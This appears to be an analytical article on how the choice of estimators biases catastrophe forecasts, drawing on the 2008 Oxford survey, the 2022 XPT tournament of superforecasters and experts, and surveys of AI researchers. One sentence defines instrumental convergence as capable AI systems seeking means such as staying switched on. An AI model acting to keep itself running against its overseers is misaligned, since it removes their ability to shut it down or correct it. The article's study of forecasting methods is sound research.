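# Study designs that correct for who gives the estimates in catastrophe forecasting

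## How the choice of estimators shifts a catastrophe estimate

Catastrophe forecasting tries to estimate the probability of events that would kill much or all of humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change or a disaster from artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers and funders use the estimates to decide which dangers to work on first. Most published estimates come from a risk-focused community, people whose work or social circle centers on preventing such events. They chose the subject, and someone who thinks a danger is negligible seldom makes a career of it. Estimator selection is the process that determines who produces catastrophe estimates, when that process is related to how high or low their estimates are.

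In most kinds of forecasting, outcomes eventually expose a bias in the choice of estimators, but estimates of human extinction can't be checked against a record of past cases. A weather service that hired only pessimists would predict too much rain, and its own records would show the error. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on existential hazards. They found that 45% of the sources, including every one on AI, relied at least in part on somebody's subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

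Records of smaller disasters give only limited help in estimating the risk of much larger ones. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, extrapolates from a catalogue of over 13,000 terrorist attacks. The death tolls fall on a straight line on a log-log plot, and extending that line to the whole human population gives a probability of 3 in a billion over fifty years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously, because the trend holds over three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation needs seven more, and because a slight downward bend in the line would cut the result a thousandfold or more.

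Using a formal model doesn't remove the estimator's influence either. Beard and colleagues describe two assessments of the chance that laboratory work on more dangerous influenza strains would start a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch, a prominent critic of such experiments, produced one with Thomas Inglesby, and Ron Fouchier, who performed them, produced the other. Both assessments used the same simple model, but their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

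### The 2008 conference survey

An early and much-cited set of catastrophe estimates came from a self-selected panel. In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford University, held a four-day meeting on global catastrophic risks. The announcement on the institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* page promised leading experts on a range of risks, invited readers to register, and included the aim to "increase academic interest in this neglected area". *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports participants' median best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100.

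| Risk before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All causes together | – | – | 19% |

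The columns matter as much as the rows because writers on the subject often conflate different outcomes. A catastrophe is an event above some threshold of deaths, and the threshold varies by study. Extinction means that no humans remain. Many surveys use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, which is either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. This can include outcomes that leave billions alive. The distinction changes estimates more for some risks than for others. For a natural pandemic, the 2008 median is a hundred times lower for extinction than for a billion deaths, while for AI the two medians are the same.

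The 19% may partly reflect who took part. Participants came from many disciplines, which guards against the enthusiasm of any one field, but all of them had thought the topic worth four days at a conference in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom call the survey informal, give no count of respondents and say that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers but concede that some may have meant zero, and counting those as zeros would lower the medians. They also warn about the pull of vivid examples and about optimism and pessimism, but they do not discuss why participants came. Beard and colleagues add that people who fill in a questionnaire at a conference may influence one another, in which case their errors no longer cancel out.

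Selection happens again when experts decide whether to answer the questionnaire. In a study of expert surveys outside catastrophe research, Steinert and Ruggeri (2020) found that scholars whose work was closest to the topic were the most likely to respond, while highly cited scholars and women were less likely to. It is mostly good that the closest scholars respond more often, but in catastrophe surveys they may also be the ones who give higher estimates.

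### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows roughly how large the effect can be. Differences between small probabilities are hard to see on a percentage scale, so the usual choice is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2, 1% has −4.6 and 0.1% has −6.9. The step from 0.1% to 1% is therefore about as large as the step from 10% to 50%.

Take a field whose members' estimates of some catastrophe follow a normal distribution in log-odds, centered on 1%, with a standard deviation of 1.5. About two thirds of the field then give answers between 0.2% and 4.3%. Suppose that all of them have read the same papers and that their differences come from temperament and guesswork. Now let only those more than one standard deviation above the center, about 16% of the field, join a risk-focused community. The average of a normal distribution's upper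 tail, cut at that point, lies 1.525 standard deviations above the center, so the joiners' average is

−4.60 + 1.5 × 1.525 = −2.31,

which corresponds to a probability of about 9%. The people who stay behind average about 0.65%. An outsider who compared the two groups would find the community fourteen times as worried as its colleagues, although its members know nothing that the others do not. Surveying more of the community would only measure the 9% more precisely.

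The sharp cutoff is a simplification, but the result does not depend on it. Suppose instead that anyone may join, and that each additional unit of log-odds doubles a person's chance of joining. As long as joining stays rare, the joiners' estimates stay normally distributed with the same spread, and the center moves up by 1.5² × ln 2, or 1.56 log-odds units, to about 4.6%. A tendency too mild for any single member to notice therefore more than quadruples the central estimate.

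The 1% estimate may still be wrong. If the field as a whole is complacent, the joiners' estimate may, by luck, be closer to the truth. But the example shows that when the people who work on this risk put it at 9%, we can't infer that they reached that figure by investigating it.

Selection can act on estimates and threats as well as on the people who give the estimates. Beard and colleagues note that risk researchers widely cite one estimate of the frequency of supervolcanic eruptions that many volcanologists consider pessimistic and that is higher than most other estimates. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) models an analyst who makes noisy estimates of a hundred threats and ranks them. The top-ranked threat tends to be one that the analyst overestimated, and with errors of about two orders of magnitude, the median overestimate of the top threat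 was a factor of roughly 60,000. titotal stresses that this figure rests on assumed inputs, since no data exist on how often extinction happens. Still, the same bias would arise if the analysts were chosen at random, so a study that corrects perfectly for estimator selection would not remove it.

### Selection or knowledge

Another possible explanation for the gap between 9% and 1%, and one more favorable to the community, is that study teaches people that the risk is higher than it looks. If the community admitted members at random, and some years of reading raised each member's estimate by 2.29 units of log-odds, their estimates would also average 9%.

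If selection works through a sharp cutoff, the community's answers can be used to tell it apart from learning, because the cutoff narrows the standard deviation of the estimates from 1.5 to about 0.67 in log-odds, while uniform learning leaves it unchanged. This test fails if selection is gradual. If each unit of log-odds multiplies the chance of joining by about 2.8, the joiners' estimates form a normal distribution centered on 9% with a standard deviation of 1.5, the same distribution that learning would produce. Collecting more answers of the same kind cannot show which process produced them.

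In a survey of AI specialists, views on catastrophic risk varied with respondents' professional group and their familiarity with safety concepts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. Of the respondents, 63% had never encountered the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the claim that highly capable AI systems, whatever their final aims, would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

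Field takes the correlation between familiarity and concern to suggest that gaps in knowledge hold concern down. But people unconvinced by the first argument they read rarely look for more or learn the terms used in later ones. Concern could therefore lead to familiarity, and the same correlation would appear even if the arguments were worthless. The sample provides no way to distinguish these explanations, and the response rate of roughly 10% adds another selection effect. Randomly assigning people to study the subject would settle the question, since chance would determine who learned about it. Field did randomly assign short reading passages within the survey, which is the right idea on a small scale, but reading a passage is a poor substitute for the years of study whose effect is in question.

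Even within the risk-focused community, estimates depend on who is surveyed. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 survey with 44 respondents, asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 70% among the five respondents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism, and 26% among those who named other employers. Another survey from the same period, with 75 respondents, found a median of 10% for existential catastrophe due to AI, though its question also covered misuse and so should have drawn higher answers. Of the 43 respondents who named an employer in that survey, one worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in the first.

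Membership probably explains only part of that difference. The second survey had fixed answers to choose from, fourteen below 10% and two above 90%, while the first had a blank to fill in. Format can affect estimates a great deal. In a public survey cited by titotal, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percent, but 1 in 15 million in a follow-up that gave examples of rare events and asked for odds of "1 in X". Estimates from two groups are comparable only if both groups answer the same question in the same format.

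The most obvious way for a study to separate selection from knowledge is to check when the gap in estimates appears. Selection would produce it before people join, while learning would produce it afterwards. But a rise after joining doesn't prove learning, because new members may pick up the group's number whether or not they also pick up the arguments. titotal describes how a respected figure's offhand 5% can become everyone else's starting point and eventually pass for the moderate view.

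### Selection that lowers estimates

Conversely, a panel recruited only from people more than one standard deviation below the field's center would average about 0.1%, so the same field can supply panels averaging 9% and 0.1% with no difference in evidence. Funding, professional loyalty or optimism could produce the low panel as easily as worry produces the high one. If the most worried 16% leave a field, its central estimate drops from 1% to 0.65%, and a later survey of experts will miss the people who left because of what they believed.

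People with high estimates may also avoid stating them publicly. Participants in the discussion of the 2021 survey suggested that a researcher who calls a risk low but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while one who calls it probable sounds like a crank. They also suggested that some researchers fear setting off a panic. If so, signed public estimates would be lower than anonymous ones. The evidence for this is weak. Another participant pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower figures than the 2021 survey.

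Many people never consider how likely a catastrophe is. titotal lists two habits that would keep their estimates low: avoiding distressing information and assuming that the future will resemble the present. A sample of outsiders therefore does not give an unbiased baseline, because it replaces people who may have entered the field out of worry with people who may never have considered the risk.

### Where a study can intervene

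One remedy is to include superforecasters, generalists with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments on short-run questions. They did not build their careers on any one danger, and a study can compare their estimates with those of domain experts, who specialize in the field a risk comes from, such as nuclear policy, biology, climate or AI. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) made this comparison, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the domain experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters.

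Such tournaments normally encourage honest forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score or payment when they report what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Someone who believes the probability is 10% expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.090 if they report 10%, and 0.1 × 0.99² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.098 if they report 1%.

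Scoring forecasters on accuracy doesn't work for extinction, because they can be rewarded only if humanity survives, and then the best score always goes to whoever said zero. Other long-run questions do resolve, but decades too late for anyone to learn from the result. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) treats this as one of several linked design problems, along with whom to recruit and in what mix, and proposes scoring forecasters partly on how well they predict one another. Other researchers have worked on the timing of the questions, what participants learn of each other's views, and how to combine many answers into one.

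| Point of intervention | How the choice of estimators gets in | Designs that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the study recruits | Volunteers bring their high or low estimates with them | A comparison group of superforecasters; a sample of the whole field |
| When it asks | Once people have joined a community, selection and learning look alike | Estimates recorded before people join, and again later |
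| What participants see of each other | Like-minded people copy one another, and dissenters fall silent | The Delphi method (repeated anonymous estimates, with a summary of the group's answers between rounds); adversarial collaboration (a joint study by people who disagree and who agree in advance on what evidence would move them); rival teams with the same evidence |
| How it pays | No outcome arrives in time to penalize a biased forecast | Reciprocal scoring (payment for predicting the median forecast of another capable group) |
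| How it combines | The average follows whoever turned up, or whoever has the bigger name | Blind aggregation (a rule that organizers fix in advance and apply without knowing who gave which estimate); performance weighting (more weight for experts who do well on test questions with known answers) |

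## Superforecasters as a comparison group for specialists

Superforecasters earned the title by answering questions that had little to do with catastrophes. In the early 2010s IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting contest on geopolitical questions. Typical questions were who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost on a given date. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers online and won the contest. Each year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project named the most accurate 2% of them superforecasters and let them work together in teams the following year.

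Superforecasters were not selected for their concern about pandemics or AI, but a difference between their estimates and those of specialists can still reflect how each group was selected, what its members know, or both.

Suppose that, in log-odds, each group's median starts from a common value, moves by an amount *s* because of how people came to be in the group, and moves by an amount *k* because of what they know. Then

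gap = (*s* of specialists − *s* of superforecasters) + (*k* of specialists − *k* of superforecasters).

A tournament measures only the gap between specialists' and superforecasters' estimates. That gap equals the specialists' selection effect if superforecasters know as much as the specialists and have no selection effect of their own, but neither condition is safe to assume. Comparing gaps across many questions can help separate expertise from temperament, because expertise in AI should not change someone's estimate of the risk of nuclear war, whereas a gloomy temperament should raise their estimates of both risks.

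### The 2022 tournament

The main comparison of this kind is the XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Tetlock runs FRI with Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger. Karger recalls in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that the idea dates from 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which includes a much-quoted table of his own estimates, and Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey to compare with them.

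The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) counts 89 of the 169 participants as superforecasters and 80 as experts. Rose Hadshar's post on the AI results, written with FRI, reverses the two numbers, but its tables list answers from 88 superforecasters. The experts applied to take part. Two analysts sorted applicants by publications and work history, and a third rater settled disagreements. Most of those chosen worked on the risks in question at universities, research laboratories or think tanks.

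The experts who signed up for the tournament were not representative of their fields, as the Forecasting Research Institute itself warned. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage of the tournament report that readers quoted under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The effective altruism movement counts existential risk among its main causes and overlaps heavily with the risk-focused community.

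In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in world population to below 5,000. Karger's team spent about six months on such definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had referred to anything from annoyance to human extinction. There were 59 questions, many with several dates. Every participant had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also received a random selection of shorter-run questions.

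Participants first made forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's. Superforecasters then joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts from all the domains, and both groups revised their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts to debate their forecasts. Finally, every team saw other teams' forecasts and had one more chance to revise. Throughout, participants also wrote out their reasons, producing more than five million words in all.

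This order suits the question of selection. The solo forecasts record the gap between the groups before they can influence each other, and the merged teams then let each group share any knowledge the other lacks. Karger and colleagues report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, so either little knowledge passed between them or it persuaded few people.

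FRI paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon enough, and gave prizes for good written explanations. For dates after 2030, it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters' estimates were low because nobody can collect a prize for predicting extinction. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts this, since most of the money depended on other things and humanity's survival would do little to show whose forecast was better. His second reason is correct, because survival to 2100 would favor a 0.38% forecast of extinction over a 3% forecast by a factor of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03.

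### Where the two groups differ

The table gives the final medians for 2100. The expert medians for AI and nuclear war come only from specialists in each risk (about 30 for AI and about ten for nuclear war), while those for all causes come from the whole expert panel.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, all causes | 9% | 20% | 0.9 |
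| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 1.8 |
| Extinction, all causes | 1% | 6% | 1.8 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.1 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 2.0 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control | 0.0043% | 0.004% | −0.1 |

FRI asked about engineered pathogens in a survey after the tournament rather than during it, because its funders feared that open discussion might spread dangerous ideas. In that survey, the superforecasters' median estimates for an engineered pathogen were 0.8% for catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction. For a natural pathogen, they were 1% and 0.0018%. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance of catastrophe from nuclear war, nearly twice their figure for AI.

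In percentage points, the groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, and FRI summarized the results that way. For extinction, however, the two gaps are nearly equal on the log-odds scale. The nuclear experts' median was about 7.4 times the superforecasters', and the AI experts' was about 7.9 times. An explanation that concerns only AI, such as generalists' failure to follow machine learning, therefore doesn't account for the nuclear gap. Both gaps are about two log-odds units, close to what selection alone produced in the worked example, which admitted only the most worried 16% of a field. Selection could account for all of each gap, though the table doesn't prove that it did.

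According to FRI's announcement, participants' estimates were highly correlated across topics, and people who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. Specialist knowledge of one risk should not carry over so easily to the others. Karger suggests that a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is may explain the correlation. There are other possible explanations, since AI might help someone build a pathogen, and a person who has read widely about catastrophes may know something about several of them. But if people had entered the field partly because of a general belief of this kind, one would expect them to share it.

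In the last row of the table, which covers asteroid strikes, solar flares and other causes outside human control, the two groups agreed almost exactly, at four in a hundred thousand. Karger had thought that experts might overestimate every risk because they are bad at small probabilities, and this result counts against that. The answer format greatly changed the public's estimates. FRI did not test whether it also affected tournament participants, but these experts could evidently give a tiny number when they had grounds for one.

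Anyone can work out a rate for asteroid impacts from the record of past ones, and to some extent the same is true of disease. For a severe pandemic from a natural pathogen, the experts gave 8% and the superforecasters 4%, a gap of 0.7 in log-odds, and Alexander regards both figures as reasonable readings of several centuries of plagues. The groups disagree more about events with no precedent. This pattern does not distinguish selection from superior knowledge, because temperament influences estimates most when data are scarce, which is also when a specialist's understanding of mechanisms matters most.

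In their answers to FRI's questions about AI, experts and superforecasters were not far apart on progress but differed far more on its consequences. The median expert expected a broadly capable AI system by 2046 and the median superforecaster by 2060. They expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038 and 2050, respectively. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

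A survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labor, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts, about a ninefold difference. On the AGI assumption, the medians for human extinction by 2100 rose to 1% and 6%, still a sixfold difference. For extinction by 2200, they were 3% and 7%, a little more than a twofold difference. The samples were small, with fewer than 25 experts, and the survey defined extinction less strictly than the tournament did. Still, a good part of the dispute seems to be over how soon powerful AI becomes lethal rather than whether it could.

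The groups' disagreement about how large the risks were had less effect on their priorities. FRI asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Both gave AI the largest share. When FRI instead asked how to spend $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on prevention, the superforecasters put nuclear war first in their final answers.

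Anyone who needs a probability rather than a ranking has to choose which group's forecasts to use. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic analysis of whether faster science is worth the added danger, treats the XPT forecasts as the gold standard for biological catastrophe. Clancy adds that they are not necessarily correct, given how much the superforecasters and the experts disagree.

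### Later panels

FRI has since brought experts and skilled forecasters together on other questions, including AI progress and the biological risks that language models may add. In 2024 it published *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* with the Open Nuclear Network, a group that works on preventing nuclear war. The study had far more nuclear specialists than the ten or so in the XPT. The median expert gave a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe (more than 10 million deaths) by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The gap is 1.7 in log-odds, so the XPT's nuclear result was probably not due to its small number of experts.

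In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who make new forecasts about AI roughly every month. The institute can therefore track how specialists' expectations change, whereas the XPT recorded them over a few months of 2022.

Forecasts of AI progress alone will not settle the dispute over risk. Superforecasters and specialists in the XPT differed by only 14 years on when a broadly capable system would arrive, but their estimates of extinction risk still differed eightfold. Karger also warns that forecast arrival dates depend heavily on who is forecasting and how the question defines advanced AI.

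### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions that FRI counts in the XPT had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. FRI published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarized them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

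Superforecasters and experts answering within their own domain were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant, which would place it at about the third percentile of the tournament.

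The averages hide large errors in opposite directions. On AI, everyone was too conservative, and the superforecasters were more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
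| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters also underestimated spending on AI training. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but by the summer of 2023 Alexander could cite a leak that put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million.

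Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, and were more accurate in the field that did change quickly.

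The four AI results are not independent evidence for the experts, because all four were decided by language models improving faster than people expected. If they were independent, one could multiply the ratios of the two groups' probabilities and get odds of about 65 to 1 for the experts' view of AI progress. The fair figure is probably closer to the ratio for any one result, which is between two and four. Being right about test scores also does not make someone right about extinction, though it does show that the experts' view of AI progress was based on more than worry.

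FRI also divided all participants into quartiles by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This was a weak test because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and such questions reward whoever gives the lowest probability. If ten independent events each have a true probability of 3%, there is a 74% chance that none of them occurs. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.38% every time gets a better Brier score than one who said 3%, despite being wrong by a factor of about eight. Two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, benefited from the same feature of the questions, and individual forecasters beat neither. The cautious participants did not score better than the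 others, even though the questions slightly favored caution.

The participants most worried about AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues argue that this is what we would see if people looked for confirmation of their views more freely when their forecasts were less likely to embarrass them. That may be right, but someone who believes that AI becomes dangerous only once it exceeds human abilities would also forecast an ordinary 2024 and an alarming 2070, without any bias. The questions that resolve in 2030 should help a little in distinguishing these explanations, because some of them cover more of the period where the groups disagree. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, to which the experts gave a probability of 9% and the superforecasters 1%.

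These results undercut most of the case for using superforecasters as a benchmark because they forecast better than specialists, at least for this set of questions. The other reason to use them is that they did not enter forecasting out of fear of catastrophe. The results don't weaken that reason, since it depends on how superforecasters came to be in the group and not on how well they score.

### Superforecasters as a selected group

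Superforecasters showed their skill on questions that resolved within about two years, most of them in politics and economics. As Hadshar acknowledges, there is little evidence that this skill extends to technical fields, to forecasts decades ahead or to unprecedented events. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) adds that tournament organizers write clear questions with measurable answers, which are rare in the real world. According to Karger, most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. A record of telling 40% from 60% is little evidence that a person can tell 0.1% from 1%, which is the distinction at issue in the dispute over extinction.

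Defenders of superforecasters usually reply that specialists have no long-run record either, so they have no better claim to be believed. Alexander also notes that both groups gave sensible answers to the questions with good historical data, such as those on natural pandemics, declared health emergencies and global warming, so neither looks incompetent. This is a fair defense of including superforecasters, but it gives no reason to prefer their estimates over those of specialists.

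Superforecasters have been selected twice. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* describes them as about 1.5% of a population that had already selected itself by volunteering. In the Good Judgment Project, 83% of the volunteers were men, 74% were US citizens and 57% had postgraduate training. The scoring matters more here, because most things stay roughly as they are over a year or two, and a person who assumes so will usually score well. A tournament may therefore promote people who habitually expect little change. That habit is a skill in a stable period, but in estimates of whether the coming century will contain something new, it would be a downward selection effect, and the *s* of superforecasters in the equation would be negative. Their errors on AI benchmarks look like this effect, and their smaller errors on hydrogen and carbon capture show the same habit improving accuracy.

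Other forecasters with good records do not all agree with the superforecasters, so the estimate from a group of good forecasters depends on who is in it. A commenter on FRI's announcement noted that several of the strongest performers in Alexander's annual contests, including the forecasting team Samotsvety and the combined forecast of the website Metaculus, put the risk of an AI catastrophe higher than the average superforecaster does. In the summer of 2022, Metaculus gave a 30% chance of a global catastrophe on a question much like the XPT's, where the superforecasters gave 9%. These comparisons don't establish that better forecasters worry more. Alexander says Metaculus is popular with people from the risk-focused community, so estimator selection has probably raised its figure too, and the commenter conceded that the sample was tiny and picked by eye.

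The tournament's date also matters, because it ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May 2023, FRI asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and they mostly did not. Over roughly the same period, Metaculus's estimate of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15%. The XPT medians for AI are best read as a comparison between two groups at one moment, not as current estimates.

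### Effort and expertise on the panel

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met there, and that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He saw only a small share of the participants, because the organizers had split them into teams. He also thought the discussion covered too many questions. The organizers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more, but he would have focused on a few decisive ones, such as how suddenly AI might surpass human ability.

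If McCluskey is right that the experts knew no more than the superforecasters, superior knowledge can't explain the experts' higher estimates. In the equation, the difference in *k* shrinks toward zero and selection has to explain more of the gap. People usually use the complaint to discredit the tournament's low figures, arguing that nobody present could explain the danger properly. If correct, it shows instead that the XPT provides little evidence about how superforecasters would respond to the best-informed specialists.

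Others described fatigue. One participant said that a single initial forecast on a pandemic question took about 90 minutes, and that feedback from their dozen mostly anonymous teammates often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another kept wanting to set up calls to find the source of a disagreement, because comment threads seemed the wrong place for it. Karger responds to the criticism that engagement was shallow by citing a later FRI project, in which 22 people each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk and still barely converged. That result makes lack of time an unlikely explanation for why the gap persisted, although it doesn't correct the XPT's own data.

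Unequal dropout is harder to dismiss. About 19% of the superforecasters left before the end, compared with 51% of the experts, so roughly 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished. If the experts who left found the exercise pointless because they thought the risks were remote, the remaining panel would be more worried than the original one. It would be less worried if those who left were specialists with alarming views who were too busy to continue. Comparing the first forecasts of the experts who left and those who stayed would show which happened.

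The published uncertainty ranges do not cover this kind of error. Readers of the announcement pointed out that the 95% intervals for total extinction risk look strikingly narrow. The upper end is only about twice the lower end for superforecasters and three times for the experts. Such an interval measures how much the median would vary across samples of similar people. It leaves out each forecaster's own doubt and any bias in who took part. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two reviews of the working paper in 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2*. The reviewers wanted further statistical measures and more formal inference, and a later comment posted for The Unjournal said the journal version did not seem to include them.

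Another reader of the announcement used the dropout figures to propose an explanation for the whole gap between superforecasters and experts. The reader argued that months of seemingly unpaid work on a forecasting tournament is a normal hobby for a superforecaster but a strange thing for a professor to agree to. Professors who do agree may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that humanity could end this century. On this account, the experts who accepted the invitation were already the more worried ones before anyone discussed the risks. One participant gave more mundane reasons for staying: he had promised to, he wanted more forecasting in the world, and he could earn money.

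The theory is speculative, but FRI could test it by adding a third group of people who are neither superforecasters nor catastrophe experts but whose time is as scarce as the experts', such as university faculty who work on unrelated subjects. Everyone would also take personality tests. If the academics who agree to take part also give high estimates, willingness to join explains part of the experts' estimates, and knowledge of the subject explains less than the XPT's two-group comparison would suggest.

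## Risk-focused communities compared with their wider fields

A risk-focused community draws its members from a larger field, such as machine learning, nuclear policy or microbiology. The people who stayed in that field are a closer comparison group than generalists with no training in it. An ideal study would start from a list of everyone in the field, compiled by a rule unrelated to opinions about catastrophe, such as having published at a major conference in the past three years. Researchers would ask a random sample from this list a question that specifies the outcome, deadline and answer format. During the same weeks, they would ask the same question of a random sample of people in the field who work mainly on preventing catastrophe, and then compare the two sets of answers.

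The samples do not need to be large. If estimates within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, 100 answers from each group are enough to estimate the gap between the averages to within about 0.4 units, and the gap between a 9% community and a 1% field is about 2.3 units. Refusals cause larger errors than small samples do. If each additional unit of log-odds in a person's estimate makes them 1.3 times as likely to answer, and few people answer overall, the answers from a field centered on 1% will center on about 1.8%. Writing to more people does not reduce this error.

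Even a flawless study of this kind could measure how far the community's estimates differ from its field's but couldn't show which are right, because the gap mixes the effects of selection and learning. The rest of the field is self-selected too, since someone who thinks AI is likely to kill people may never take a job building it. A gap near zero would be easier to interpret. It would mean that selection within the field had little effect on the estimates, unless the effects of selection and learning had cancelled out.

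### AI researchers and AI safety specialists

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie described in 1973. About half of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

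Müller and Bostrom's survey, from 2012 and 2013, came closer to the ideal design because four groups answered the same questionnaire. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives each group's average for the two extremes.

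| Group | Invited | Answered | Extremely bad | Extremely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its risks | 111 | 65% | 24% | 28% |
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% | 17% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% | 20% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% | 31% |

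The people at the AGI conferences gave existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most-cited authors did, a gap of 1.3 in log-odds. They also gave more weight to an extremely good outcome, so pessimism doesn't explain their answers well. They seem to have expected advanced AI to matter more, for better or worse. They were not a risk-focused community in the strict sense, since most of them did technical work and hoped to see general AI built. The groups with the highest response rates were also the most worried, as would happen if worried people were more likely to respond. But Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences behind the two most responsive groups, so those groups may have responded more because they knew who was writing to them.

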